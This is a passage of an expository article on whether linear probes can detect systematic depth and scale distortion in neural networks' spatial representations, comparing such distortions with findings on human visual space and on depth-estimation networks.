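# Can probes detect metric distortion in learned spatial world-models?

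## Spatial world-models, probes and the kinds of geometric distortion

Many neural networks encode information about where things are. A network that steers a robot arm must encode the position of the cup the arm is reaching for, and a network that estimates depth from a photograph computes how far away each surface is. Researchers look for such information with probes, small models that predict a known property, such as an object's position, from a network's internal activity. When a probe succeeds, the information is usually there, but this doesn't establish that the network represents distances accurately.

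Suppose a robot's network places every object at half its true depth, meaning its distance straight ahead of the camera, but gets sideways positions right. It places a cup 2 m ahead at 1 m, a chair at 4 m at 2 m, and a door at 6 m at 3 m, so when the arm reaches for the cup, it stops short. A researcher then trains a probe to predict the true depths from the network's activity. The probe predicts 2, 4 and 6 m without error, because the network's depths are always exactly half the true ones and the probe can learn to double them.

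Real networks also make this kind of error, though less neatly. *Seeing to Drive on a Single Board* (2026) describes a small depth network for a robot's onboard camera. Its developers trained it to imitate a larger network, using a scoring rule that ignored the overall scale and offset of the depths. On simulated props the small network inherited a range bias of about −30%. Further training on exact values from the simulator cut the bias to about −7%.

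### World-models and probes

A spatial probe is used to detect a spatial world-model, meaning internal states of a system that represent where things are and can guide its outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is the living room and everything in it. The world-model is only the robot's state on a floor plan, which is enough to determine where the motors should take it next. They require that some simple function, often a linear one, recover this state from the network's activity, because a complicated enough function could extract almost anything from almost any network. They add that if an equally simple function could recover the state directly from the raw camera input, the network has not learned it.

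*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya et al., 2025) describes a spatial world-model as a set of objects with coordinates in three-dimensional space, such as a bag at (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) and a cat at the origin. The analysis leaves out distances and concentrates on relations such as "left of" and "behind". These relations are a reasonable place to start, but halving every depth would leave them all unchanged.

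A neural network computes in layers. For a given input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, and passes it on. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot-control network in which each layer computes a correction and adds it to the activation it receives. This network computes a separate vector for each of many small pieces of the input, and the researchers average these into a single vector per moment.

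A linear probe turns such a vector into a prediction by a weighted sum. With *a* for the activation and *d* for the true depth, the predicted depth is

d̂ = w · a + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is an offset. To train it, the researcher runs the network on scenes with known depths, records the activations and sets some of the scenes aside; Bhardwaj and colleagues keep back 20%. On the remaining scenes, least squares finds the w and b that make the total squared error smallest. A common variant, ridge regression, also penalises large weights, which helps to stop a probe with hundreds of them from fitting accidents of the training scenes. The network itself stays frozen throughout. The researcher then scores the probe on the scenes it has never met. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026)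 uses five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, scores on the other fifth, and repeats until every fifth has had its turn.

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true quantity that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(dᵢ − d̂ᵢ)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d̄ is the average true depth. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always returns the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. If three held-out objects stand at 2, 4 and 6 m and the probe predicts 2.5, 4 and 5.5 m, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 8, so R² is about 0.94.

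The halved-depth robot reports 1, 2 and 3 m for true depths of 2, 4 and 6 m. Compared directly with the true depths, its raw figures have an R² of −0.75, which is worse than predicting the average every time. But a linear probe fitted to those figures by least squares has w = 2 and b = 0, which gives an R² of 1. The fitted probe reverses the halving, as it would any uniform stretch, shear or shift of the whole map.

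Probes on real networks are less accurate, though their results are often still impressive. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reads depth from an image network with a linear probe of only 769 parameters. The probe does best at the eighth layer, with an average error of 0.875 m, compared with about 1.07 m for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) probes MolmoBot, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulated houses not used to fit the probes, they reached an R² of 0.92 for the gripper's position and 0.75 for the target object's.

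The random-weight comparison matters because untrained networks can also produce a high R². Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two-dimensional positions, in scrambled form, through untrained networks. Once those networks were about 100 units wide, linear probes recovered the positions with an R² close to 1, as good as from trained networks. Only the reverse prediction, from true positions to activations, distinguished the trained networks from the random ones. At a width of 1,024 units, the positions accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and for about 20% in a random one. A linear probe can therefore recover the positions from the random network even though most of the variation in its activations has no linear relation to them.

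### A ladder of transformations

Halving the depth is one way a map can be wrong. Felix Klein's *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (1872) gave the standard way to classify the others. Klein proposed characterising each geometry by a group of transformations and the properties that all of them preserve. Larger groups preserve fewer properties. *A Hierarchy of Geometries* (Triggs, 1998) nests four of these groups, from projective, the largest, through affine and similarity to rigid. Topological transformations, which Klein treats under the old name *analysis situs*, preserve even fewer properties than projective ones. In the table below, the transformations in each row preserve everything that those in the rows above preserve, provided that no point of the scene goes to infinity.

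| Transformation | What it may do | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | Bend and stretch continuously, without tearing or gluing | What connects to what; what lies inside a closed curve |
| Projective | Distort as perspective does | Straight lines; the cross-ratio, a ratio of length ratios among four points on a line |
| Affine | Stretch along one direction, shear, shift | Parallels; ratios of lengths along a line; ratios of areas |
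| Similarity | Enlarge or shrink evenly, rotate, reflect, shift | Angles; all ratios of lengths |
| Rigid | Rotate, reflect, shift | Lengths |

A square on the floor shows the differences. Its sides are 2 m long, its near and far edges are 2 m and 4 m ahead of the robot, and its corners are 1 m to the left and right of the robot's midline.

Halving the depths moves the edges to 1 m and 2 m, so the square becomes a rectangle 2 m wide and 1 m deep. Opposite sides remain parallel, and every shape on the floor loses half its area. The scaling does not preserve angles, so the diagonals, which crossed at 90° in the square, cross at about 53° in the rectangle. *Projective Geometry and Transformations of 2D*, a chapter of Hartley and Zisserman's textbook *Multiple View Geometry*, shows the same effect on a tiled floor, where an affine distortion turns a circular pattern into an ellipse.

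This is an affine distortion only because the sideways positions don't change. Many systems compute sideways position from a pixel's direction and depth. In such a system, underestimating depth by half would also halve the sideways offset, and the whole floor would shrink evenly towards the camera, which is a similarity transformation and a much milder fault.

One projective distortion moves each point with sideways position x and depth d to sideways position 4x/(d + 2) and depth 4d/(d + 2). The near corners of the square do not move. The far corners move in to 0.67 m either side of the midline, at a depth of 2.67 m, so the two sides of the square are no longer parallel and would meet 4 m ahead of the robot if extended. The spacing also becomes uneven. The near half of the square takes up 0.4 m of depth and the far half 0.27 m, so no single stretch factor could correct both. This is a mild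 example. *Summary of Plane Projective Transformations* (Fisher, 1997) states that a projective map can turn a square into any four-sided figure, as long as no three corners fall in a line.

In the last case, every length is doubled, so the square is now 4 m on each side and begins 4 m ahead. Doubling preserves every angle and every ratio of lengths but makes every length wrong. Triggs remarks that space at this level has all the familiar properties except a notion of absolute length, and Klein did not count absolute size as a geometric property. But absolute size matters for a gripper, which has to close to a particular width in centimetres.

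### Metric distortion, noise and inconsistency

Metric distortion is a systematic difference between represented and true distances or angles. All three altered squares have it under this definition. However, *Projective Geometry and Transformations of 2D* uses "metric structure" for structure that is correct up to a similarity, and the doubled square would meet that standard.

How much a distortion matters depends on the task. Linton, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, describe how computer-vision researchers in the early 1990s came to think that many tasks don't require distances, and built affine methods for navigation and object recognition. Linton and colleagues take seriously the possibility that human and animal vision also work with partial or distorted models.

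Noise differs from a regular error like halving because it has no pattern. If the network put the cup at 2.1 m in one frame and 1.9 m in the next, averaging over enough frames would give a depth close to the true 2 m. Averaging the halved depths would still give 1 m. Noise lowers a probe's R² because no choice of weights can predict it, while a perfectly regular halving leaves R² at 1. A network whose depths are slightly noisy but right on average can therefore score lower than one that halves every depth.

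A system with metric distortion can still be internally consistent, meaning that its spatial representations or judgements agree with one another under some geometry, whether or not they match the world. Suppose instead that a system puts the chair 3 m from the table, the table 4 m from the door, and the chair 9 m from the door. These judgements are inconsistent because no three points in ordinary space have those distances: the 7 m route through the table would be shorter than the direct route. *Theory of Space* (2026), which tests the spatial beliefs that AI models form while exploring a scene, scores the correctness of the final map separately from the agreement between local and global beliefs.

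Halving depth produces no such contradiction. For example, the chair could be on the robot's midline at a depth of 2 m, the table 3 m to its right at the same depth, and the door on the midline at a depth of 10 m.

| Pair | True distance | Distance with depth halved |
|---|---|---|
| Chair to table | 3 m | 3 m |
| Chair to door | 8 m | 4 m |
| Table to door | 8.54 m | 5 m |

The halved distances of 3, 4 and 5 m satisfy the triangle inequality, since no side of the triangle is longer than the other two together. They also satisfy the other axioms of distance: each object is at zero distance from itself and a positive distance from the others, and the distance from chair to door equals the distance from door to chair. Ordinary distances between any three separate points satisfy these axioms, even if the points are in the wrong places. But the door is actually 2.7 times as far from the chair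 as the table is, and on the halved map it is only 1.3 times as far. Checking the axioms can therefore detect a map whose distances are inconsistent with each other, but not one that is evenly squashed.

### Stored and used geometry

A network can compress depth internally without making the robot's reach too short, because stored geometry can differ from used geometry. Stored geometry is the distances and angles among a model's activation vectors, under a stated way of measuring them. Used geometry is the distances and angles in the world that the model's outputs act on or report. If later layers double the robot's halved depth on its way to the motors, the stored geometry is compressed, the used geometry is right, and the arm reaches the cup. On a paper map, the stored geometry is the centimetres between two towns, and the used geometry is the kilometres a walker sets out to cover after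 reading the scale bar. With the right scale bar, a map of any size gives the walker the right distance, but with the wrong one even a perfectly drawn map misleads. A probe is like a new scale bar that the researcher fits to the known distances, and it plays no part in what the robot does.

The phrase "under a stated way of measuring them" is needed because activations have no units and most of the numbers in them may have nothing to do with position. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* measures MolmoBot's activations within the three dimensions that carry the gripper's position. When the gripper moves by a known step in the world, an orthogonal map predicts the resulting shift in those dimensions well. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect space but cannot stretch one direction more than another, so the stored geometry is roughly faithful for position.

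MolmoBot represents the distance from gripper to target along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm. As the gripper approaches the target, the activations trace an L, although the physical distance decreases smoothly. Linear probes can decode the distance in both ranges (R² of 0.70 for the near range and 0.81 for the far range), but neither score reveals the bend in the path.

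Stored information may also fail to reach the outputs. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activation has two parts. One part contains a world-model, but later layers read only the other. A probe on the whole activation would recover the depths, but the arm's movements would not depend on them. To find out whether a network uses the depths it stores, a researcher has to change them and see whether the arm moves differently.

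## Distortion and consistency in human visual space

People make an error much like that of the robot that halves every depth. In an open field, a gap between two stakes looks about half as long when it runs away from the observer as when it runs from left to right. Psychologists have studied such errors for more than a century using only people's judgements, such as which gap is longer, how wide an angle looks, or where the middle of a line falls. They cannot record visual space, the space a person sees, the way researchers record activations for a probe. The judgements are outputs, so they are evidence about used geometry.

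### Inferring a geometry from judgements

Wagner, Hatfield and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiating between Affine and Perspective-Based Models for the Geometry of Visual Space*, distinguish two research strategies. One, the intrinsic approach, compares a person's judgements with one another and ignores the physical layout. This can work because each geometry limits which judgements fit together. The corners of a quadrilateral add up to 360° on a flat surface, more on a sphere, and less on a saddle-shaped (negatively curved) surface. If someone's judged corners add up to 330°, a researcher can conclude, without knowing the figure's true shape, that either the space the person sees is not flat or the four judgements do not describe a single figure.

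The extrinsic approach looks for a transformation from true physical positions to reported ones. A probe does something similar in the opposite direction, mapping the representation to the true positions.

The most famous intrinsic theory is Rudolf Luneburg's, from the 1940s. In the "alley" experiments of Hillebrand and Blumenfeld, people who were asked to make two lines or walls look parallel set them to spread apart with distance. To explain this, Luneburg proposed that visual space is hyperbolic, with the same negative curvature everywhere. Later tests by Tarow Indow, under a range of viewing conditions, generally supported negative curvature. Some researchers still defend curved models. *The Riemannian Geometry Theory of Visually-Guided Movement Accounts for Afterimage Illusions* (2022), for example, derives a warped visual space from the way images on the retina shrink with distance.

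However, the alleys are weaker evidence for curvature than they seem. Parallel railway tracks appear to converge, so a pair of tracks would have to spread apart with distance to look parallel, even in a flat visual space. Erkelens (2015), in *The extent of visual space inferred from perspective angles*, explains similar settings of "parallel" bars this way, without curvature.

### Squashed fields and converging tracks

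The leading extrinsic models are simpler than Luneburg's. One of them comes from an experiment in which Mark Wagner pounded stakes at random into a large, flat, grassy field. Observers judged the distances between pairs of stakes and the angles formed by sets of three, using four different methods of judgement. Wagner then compared twelve candidate formulas with the results. One of the two that fitted best was an affine contraction, which leaves sideways distances alone and shrinks depth by a constant factor c:

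s′ = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (c(y₁ − y₂))²)

Here s′ is the perceived distance between two stakes, x is sideways position and y is depth. On average c was 0.45. Two stakes that are 3 m apart sideways and 4 m apart in depth are actually 5 m apart, but the formula gives a perceived distance of √(9 + 3.24), or about 3.5 m.

The same contraction should distort angles. With c at 0.45, a right angle that opens directly towards or away from the observer should look about 132° wide, and one that opens to the side should look about 48° wide. The judged angles erred in these directions, and a c of 0.48 fitted them best. This agreement matters more than either value alone because observers judged distances and angles separately, and both sets of judgements fit nearly the same squashed but flat space. In a three-dimensional follow-up, Wagner and Feldman found a looser agreement in good light (0.52 for distances,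 0.62 for angles) and stronger compression when they removed some visual information.

However, c varies with distance. Wagner and Gambino pooled earlier studies and found that c is above 1 for objects nearer than about a metre, so their depth looks stretched. Beyond a metre, c falls below 1, dropping quickly at first, then more slowly after about 7 m, and levelling off near 0.5. Their own experiment confirmed this pattern. Because c varies with distance, the map from physical to visual space does not preserve ratios of lengths along a line, so it is not affine.

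Gary Hatfield, a philosopher, has a different objection to the affine model. An object 10 m ahead and 3 m to the right lies about 17° off straight ahead. Shrink its depth to 4.5 m without moving it sideways, and it lies about 34° off. People do not make errors of that size about direction, which they judge very accurately. Hatfield therefore proposed that visual space contracts along the lines of sight. If lines that run away from the observer converge at a finite apparent distance v, then

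x′ = xv/(y + v) and y′ = yv/(y + v)

Height follows the same rule as x. The transformation is projective and, apart from overall scale, has the same form as the one that turned the robot's floor square into a figure with converging sides. Alberta Gilinsky had published very similar equations for perceived size and distance in 1951.

Suppose that v is 10 m and the observer looks down the middle of a corridor 2 m wide.

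| True depth | Apparent depth | Apparent width of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m | 1 m |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 90 m | 9 m | 0.2 m |

The walls converge, and nothing can look further away than 10 m. The 20 m between the first two rows shrink to 2.5 m, and the 60 m between the last two shrink to 1.5 m. But x′/y′ always equals x/y, so every object stays in its true direction. The floor also appears to rise. If it is 1.6 m below the eye, at a depth of 10 m it looks only 0.8 m below. Ooi and He tested this prediction and found that people see level ground as sloping upwards, by about the amount the equations give.

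### Squares on a corridor floor

Both models compress depth, so rough judgements of distance cannot easily distinguish them. Wagner and colleagues used angles instead. They taped five squares with 0.5 m sides to a corridor floor, one behind another, with their near edges between 0.5 m and 8 m from the observer. A simple affine contraction would leave every corner looking like a right angle, as it did with the robot's square. Under the perspective model, the sides converge, so the near corners should look smaller than 90° and the far corners larger, with all four adding up to 360°.

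In each of two experiments, thirty people matched how large every corner looked by opening a cardboard wedge with a protractor hidden on its back. They were told that the corners were physically 90°. On average, the near corners looked smaller than the far ones, at 83.7° versus 87.4° in the first experiment and 84.2° versus 88.2° in the second. The simple affine model cannot explain this difference.

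But the far corners were also judged to be less than 90°, which the perspective model does not predict. The judged corners of the farthest square added up to about 316° in one experiment and 331° in the other, whereas the corners of a flat four-sided figure add up to 360°. Wagner and colleagues suggest that visual space becomes more negatively curved with distance. They also consider that the method could have lowered the answers, because every setting in the first experiment started with the wedge closed. In the second, half the settings started with the wedge fully open, and these averaged only about 2° more than the others. The shortfall at the farthest square averaged at least 7° per corner, so the starting position explains little of it.

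It is less clear that the shortfall is evidence of curvature. Inferring curvature from the corners assumes that all four judgements describe one figure in one space. People might instead judge each corner separately, and give lower answers for distant squares because their images are smaller. To prevent this, the second experiment used an instruction to report "the apparent number of degrees", but an instruction can't guarantee how people make a judgement.

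### Stereo vision can be wrong and consistent

Some of the clearest evidence of distortion comes from stereo vision, which gets depth from disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. In an experiment by Elizabeth Johnston, people adjusted the depth of a half-cylinder, visible only through disparity, until its cross-section looked circular. They made it too shallow at a viewing distance of 53.5 cm and too deep at 214 cm. Stereo vision therefore exaggerates depth close up and compresses it further away. Scarfe and Hibbard (2025), in *A Bayesian model of distance perception from ocular convergence*, put the crossover at about 80 cm. Wagner and Gambino found that c passes through 1 at a similar distance, about a metre, although they drew on very different tasks.

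*Bilateral Symmetry Has No Effect on Stereoscopic Shape Judgments* (2021) argues against blaming these errors on flat computer screens. The eye's focus indicates a flat surface however deep the displayed object is supposed to be. Focus is most informative at close range, so this conflict should flatten near objects the most, but Johnston's near objects looked too deep. Other researchers have found similar errors with real objects.

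Johnston's observers misjudged shape in a regular way. Linton and colleagues report that James Todd and colleagues tested whether stereo judgements nevertheless agree with one another by having people bisect lines in different directions. The map from physical to visual space was not affine, but the bisections were consistent with one another, as they would be in a space with affine structure.

A map that halves every depth is consistent, and one that compresses depth unevenly can be too. Suppose that a person's perceived depth, in some private unit, is the square root of true depth in metres. Asked for the midpoint between markers at 1 m and 9 m, this person sees depths of 1 and 3, aims for 2, and points to a true depth of 4 m. The right answer is 5 m. The person then places the midpoints of the two halves (1 to 4 m and 4 to 9 m) at 2.25 m and 6.25 m, which are also wrong, but places the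 midpoint between those two new points at 4 m again. Because the settings are physically wrong but consistent with each other, an extrinsic test would detect the error and an intrinsic test based on bisections would not.

### Is there one visual space?

For bisections in stereo vision, then, a distorted space can be orderly. Other combinations of judgements fit together much less well.

Erkelens and two other people stood, knelt and lay between the rails on a straight stretch of disused railway, and used a pair of compasses to match the angle at which the rails appeared to converge. For someone standing, the rails form an angle of 48° in the image that reaches the eye. In a visual space that ran to 100 m or more, the angle would look smaller than 1°. The judged angles fell in between and imply that the rails meet at an apparent distance of only 1.02 to 5.97 m, depending on the person and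 eye height.

None of the three observers experienced the track as six metres long. They were convinced that the vanishing point lay far beyond the computed distance, and other studies have found that people judge distances accurately up to about 20 m on flat ground. The angles and distances therefore cannot come from one perspective space. Erkelens concludes that visual space may be a handy way to describe local responses "but not much else". With three observers the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 6 m and 100 m is too large to be sampling error. The mismatch between angles and distances also weakens the case for curvature, because researchers have built curved models by combining judgements of the two.

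Linton and colleagues list many more conflicts. People's estimates of an object's depth are inconsistent with their estimates of its slant and curvature, and their judgements of relative depth are inconsistent with those of absolute distance. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, the perceived length of a line does not match the perceived positions of its ends. In one virtual-reality study, people's judgements did not even put the objects in a consistent order.

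Jan Koenderink responds that observers hold many fragmentary representations that contradict one another, which does them no harm because the physical world they act in is consistent. Koenderink and colleagues have also argued that a researcher can assemble a person's local depth judgements into a coherent global map, even though the person cannot. If so, it would be a mistake to attribute the map to the observer, because its consistency would come from the researcher's reconstruction.

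Smeets and Brenner (2023) go further in *The cost of aiming for the best answers*, proposing that people make each perceptual judgment using whichever information suits it, so the judgments together need not fit any possible scene. After staring at a waterfall, for example, people see a nearby rock drift upwards for many seconds, yet it never appears to get any higher, because judgments of motion and position come from different processes.

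Their best example concerns flashes of light that appear just as the eyes jump to a new target. People report these flashes as closer to the target than they were, which many researchers have described as a compression of visual space. If space were compressed, the background would shrink along with the flash, and a flash on a green patch would still appear to be on green. Smeets and Brenner's group tested this with a background of red and green parts, and people readily placed flashes from the green part on the red part. People also do not report a compressed flash when asked about its size. Compression therefore describes people's reports of the flash's position, but wrongly predicts which color they place it on and what size they report.

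This does not rule out every notion of visual space. *From pictures to reality* (Vishwanath, 2023) suggests a middle position, with separate encodings for the distance from observer to object, the distances between objects, and shape. Each encoding could be orderly even where it disagrees with the others. Wagner's two similar values of c are still a reason to think that some judgements share a geometry, but a researcher has to show which ones do.

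### Whether vision estimates metric depth

Vision scientists also disagree about why the distortions exist. For the past 25 years the dominant view has been that vision estimates the true layout of a scene from noisy cues, such as texture, shading and disparity. In the standard version, each cue is right on average, and vision averages the cues, giving more weight to the less noisy ones. The theory accounts for noise easily but has difficulty explaining systematic distortion.

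Domini (2023), in *The case against probabilistic inference*, drops the assumption that cues are right on average. On this "intrinsic constraint" theory, each cue produces a depth proportional to the true depth z, with a strength k that depends on conditions such as lighting and surface material. The cues combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

ẑ = √((k₁z)² + (k₂z)²)

Suppose a bump is 10 mm deep, and the texture and disparity cues have strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. Alone, the cues give depths of 6 mm and 8 mm. Together they give 10 mm, whereas a weighted average would fall between 6 and 8 mm. According to Domini, cues are combined this way so that the combined depth responds strongly to changes in the object and weakly to changes in lighting or material.

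Supporters of averaging often cite the finding that people detect smaller differences in depth with two cues than with one. Domini's formula predicts this too. If people notice a change only when perceived depth changes by 1 mm, the formula predicts that true depth must change by 1.67 mm with texture alone, 1.25 mm with disparity alone and 1 mm with both. Given the two single-cue thresholds, the averaging model also predicts 1 mm with both cues. Testing between the two theories therefore requires measuring how much depth people see.

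Kemp, Cesanek and Domini (2023), in *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues*, made that comparison with rippled surfaces. Eleven people, including the three authors, adjusted a wavy line to match the depth they saw. Each cue alone gave biased depths, and the two together gave more depth than either, by an amount that the formula predicted from the single-cue results without further adjustment. Defenders of averaging might attribute the single-cue biases to the flatness of the screen. Another experiment counts against this explanation, because perceived depth did not fall when Kemp and colleagues made the cues to flatness more reliable. These results support the theory, but they come from a small group and a single type of surface.

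Linton (2023), in *Minimal theory of 3D vision*, proposes, more radically, that stereo vision doesn't estimate the depth of objects at all. The two eyes receive conflicting flat images, and stereo depth is just the result of the visual system fitting them together. Size and distance come later, from learned associations. Linton's main example is an arrangement of mirrors that artificially widens the gap between the eyes and makes a landscape look like a miniature model. When a viewer opens and closes one eye, nothing jumps nearer or shrinks. Linton concludes that the impression of smallness is a judgement about the scene, not part of how it looks. Much of the case rests on demonstrations that readers try for themselves, but Linton also argues that people are often wrong about their own visual experience, so the proposal needs more measurements.

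Those who think that vision does estimate metric depth have several replies. Michael Landy and colleagues allow that the nervous system may not have developed the mechanisms to estimate it perfectly. Errors in perceived depth therefore don't prove that vision isn't estimating metric depth.

Scarfe and Hibbard offer a more specific explanation for people's well-known tendency to underestimate distance when their main cue is vergence, the inward turn of the eyes. For eyes 6.5 cm apart, looking at a point 1 m away turns each eye inwards by about 1.86°. An error of 0.79° inwards corresponds to a distance of 70 cm, and the same error outwards to 174 cm. Overestimates are therefore spread over a wider range of distances than underestimates, so each distance in that range is less likely, and the most likely distance is nearer than the true one. With 0.79° of noise, their model closely fits earlier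 measurements of people's errors (R² = 0.92), and other researchers have measured comparable noise in vergence.

So a system built to estimate distance accurately could still be consistently wrong. However, this explanation assumes that people report the most likely distance. If they reported the median of the possible distances, there would be almost no bias, and if they reported the mean, they would overestimate. Scarfe and Hibbard chose the rule that matched the known errors, so the fit is weaker support for the explanation than its R² suggests.

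Another reply is that experiments distort perceived depth by leaving out information. Rogers (2023), in *When is a disparity not a disparity?*, argues that theories since Descartes have treated vision as locating points in empty space, whereas people evolved on textured ground, which makes it unnecessary to scale disparities by distance. Guan and Banks (2016), in *Stereoscopic depth constancy*, supplied the missing cues with a display that gave correct vergence, focus and vertical disparity. Four people compared the depth of ridged surfaces at 77 cm and 143 cm. A small ridge produces only about 29% as much disparity at the far distance as at the near one. The participants still matched the true depths closely, and their small errors suggest that they slightly underestimated the change in distance.

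This is the best evidence here that human vision can compensate for distance, but it shows constancy, which is weaker than accuracy. People compared one depth with another, so their matches would have been just as good if every ridge had looked 30% too shallow at both distances. Johnston's task could have revealed that error because it compared depth with height.

The choice of task affects the results in other experiments too. Norman and colleagues, whose work Linton and colleagues review, studied how people judge the relations between objects around them. Whether they found a Euclidean space or one compressed in depth depended on the task, not the objects. Glennerster and colleagues likewise found that stereo depth constancy varies with the task. Even if a person's bisections agree with one another, they may not agree with that person's judgements of slant or distance, and they may not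 be in the right place.

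## Depth and scale errors in the outputs of vision networks

A depth network estimates how far away things in a photograph are, much as Wagner's observers judged distances in the field. Its estimates are easier to study than theirs because it outputs a depth for every pixel, and researchers can compare most of these depths with readings from a laser scanner or a depth camera. Like the observers' judgements, the estimates are evidence about used geometry. The network also has less information than a person in a field. A single photograph provides no disparity or vergence, and geometry alone cannot determine distances in metres from it.

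### Why one image cannot fix scale

In a pinhole camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a small hole to the sensor. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead lands on the sensor at

u = fX/Z and v = fY/Z

where f is the focal length, the distance from the hole to the sensor, here in pixels. Now multiply every size and distance in the scene by k:

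u = f(kX)/(kZ) = fX/Z

The k cancels for v too, so no point in the image moves. If f is 1,000 pixels, a chair 1 m tall at a depth of 4 m is 250 pixels tall in the image, and so is a chair 2 m tall at 8 m. A kitchen and an exact miniature copy of it can produce the same photograph. In terms of the ladder of transformations, a single image from a camera with a known focal length leaves a similarity transformation of the scene undetermined.

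A second photograph from another position doesn't reveal the scale unless we know how far the camera moved, because a scene k times larger would produce the same two photographs if the camera moved k times as far. Networks that learn depth from video without measured depths therefore recover it only up to an unknown scale factor, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Averages Hide*.

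An unknown focal length adds another ambiguity. Multiply f and every depth by k, but leave the heights and sideways positions alone:

u = (kf)X/(kZ) = fX/Z

The 1 m chair is also 250 pixels tall if it stands at 8 m and f is 2,000 pixels, so the image is again unchanged. This time the scene has stretched only in depth, which is an affine distortion. The robot that halved every depth but got sideways positions right could have made this error by assuming half its camera's true focal length.

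So a network that gives depths in metres must use something other than projection, and the obvious candidate is familiar size. Chairs are usually about a metre tall, so a chair 250 pixels tall is probably about 4 m away. Some images contain nothing of familiar size, such as Jiang and colleagues' example of a photograph of a blank wall, which could be 1 m or 5 m away.

### Aligning depths before scoring them

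Since geometry leaves scale open, researchers have often left it out of both training and scoring. In 2014 David Eigen and colleagues proposed an error measure that ignores overall scale, and it is still in use. The developers of MiDaS, a family of depth networks, wanted to train on many datasets with different depth ranges, and used a measure that ignores an added constant as well. A common version works as follows. For each image, least squares finds the scale s and shift t that bring the network's outputs o closest to the true depths z,

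z ≈ s·o + t

and the score counts only the error that remains.

Two imaginary networks estimate the depths of four points whose true depths are 1, 4, 9 and 16 m. The "halving" network halves each true depth and adds 1 m. The "square-root" network returns the square root of each true depth.

| True depth | Halving network | After alignment | Square-root network | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
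| 1 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 1 m | 0 m |
| 4 m | 3 m | 4 m | 2 m | 5 m |
| 9 m | 5.5 m | 9 m | 3 m | 10 m |
| 16 m | 9 m | 16 m | 4 m | 15 m |

For the halving network, the best fit has s = 2 and t = −2. It reduces the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) from 3.95 m to zero, but a robot that used the raw outputs would still stop 7 m short of the farthest point.

The square-root network has a worse fault, because it compresses far depths more than near ones and no scale and shift can undo that. Alignment still cuts its error from 6.78 m to 1 m, since with only four points a straight line fits the curve closely enough to hide most of the distortion. The remaining errors are small but follow a pattern, with depths too near at both ends and too far in the middle.

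Many networks, including most versions of MiDaS, output disparity, which here means a quantity proportional to one over depth. Researchers then usually align the disparities and convert the result to depth, and this hides a different distortion. Hatfield's perspective formula for human vision, y′ = yv/(y + v), can be rewritten as

1/y′ = 1/y + 1/v

The compression therefore only adds a constant to disparity. A network that output the depths Hatfield's model predicts for the corridor, with nothing further away than 10 m, would get a perfect score after a shift in disparity.

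Aligning predictions before scoring them is still reasonable, because if only the scale is wrong, a user who knows one length in the scene can correct every depth. But a score computed after alignment is no evidence that a network gets scale, offset or overall compression right.

### People and networks on the same photographs

To compare the errors of networks and people, researchers need estimates from both of the distance in metres to the same points. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, picked eight points in each of 654 photographs of indoor scenes from NYU Depth V2, a standard test set with depths from a depth camera. Online participants saw four points at a time and set a bar for each to show its distance from the camera. Of 898 participants, 742 passed a reliability check, which left about 19 judgements per point.

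The participants' depth judgements had a root-mean-square error of 1.26 m and correlated only moderately with the true depths, at 0.67. When Kubota and Fukiage split the participants at random into two halves and averaged the judgements within each half, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.90. Some of that agreement arose because the true depths influenced everyone's judgements. To remove this effect, Kubota and Fukiage used a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two sets of numbers correlate after removing from both the part that a third set predicts. With true depth as the third set, the halves still correlated at 0.81, so people shared most of their errors.

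One shared error was compression. A single curve fitted to all the images together gave

judged depth ≈ 2.37·z^0.543 − 0.81

where z is the true depth in metres. According to this curve, people judge a point at 1 m to be at about 1.6 m, a point at 4 m to be at 4.2 m, and a point at 8 m to be at 6.5 m. The exponent of about 0.54 is close to a square root. The participants were looking at small pictures on flat screens with both eyes, which may have added to the compression, although Wagner's observers in an open field compressed depth too.

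This curve accounts for less than half of the variation in the judgements (an R² of 0.469), because people also made errors that differed from picture to picture. Kubota and Fukiage therefore fitted a fuller formula:

z_ans ≈ a_z·z^γ + a_x·p_x + a_y·p_y + b

Here z_ans is the judged depth and γ is the exponent, estimated once from all the images. The other four numbers are fitted separately to each image. Alignment removes only two of these, the scale a_z and the shift b. The positions p_x and p_y run from −1 to 1 across and down the picture, so a_x and a_y are shears that tilt the whole scene, making one side, or the top or bottom, look nearer.

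The vertical shear was large, averaging −2.03, so a point at the very bottom of the picture would look about 4 m nearer than a point at the very top with the same true depth. The horizontal shear averaged almost zero, but it was not random. In any given picture, two separate groups of people tended to see the same side as too near, with a correlation of 0.58 between the groups.

### How much the affine fit proves

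Kubota and Fukiage compared four versions of the formula by R² and by partial correlation. For the partial correlation, they fitted each version to the judgements of half the participants, then correlated the depths it predicted with the judgements of the other half.

| Fitted formula | R² | Agreement with the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all images | 0.469 | 0.155 |
| Scale and shift per image | 0.715 | 0.479 |
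| Scale, shift and shears per image | 0.985 | 0.807 |
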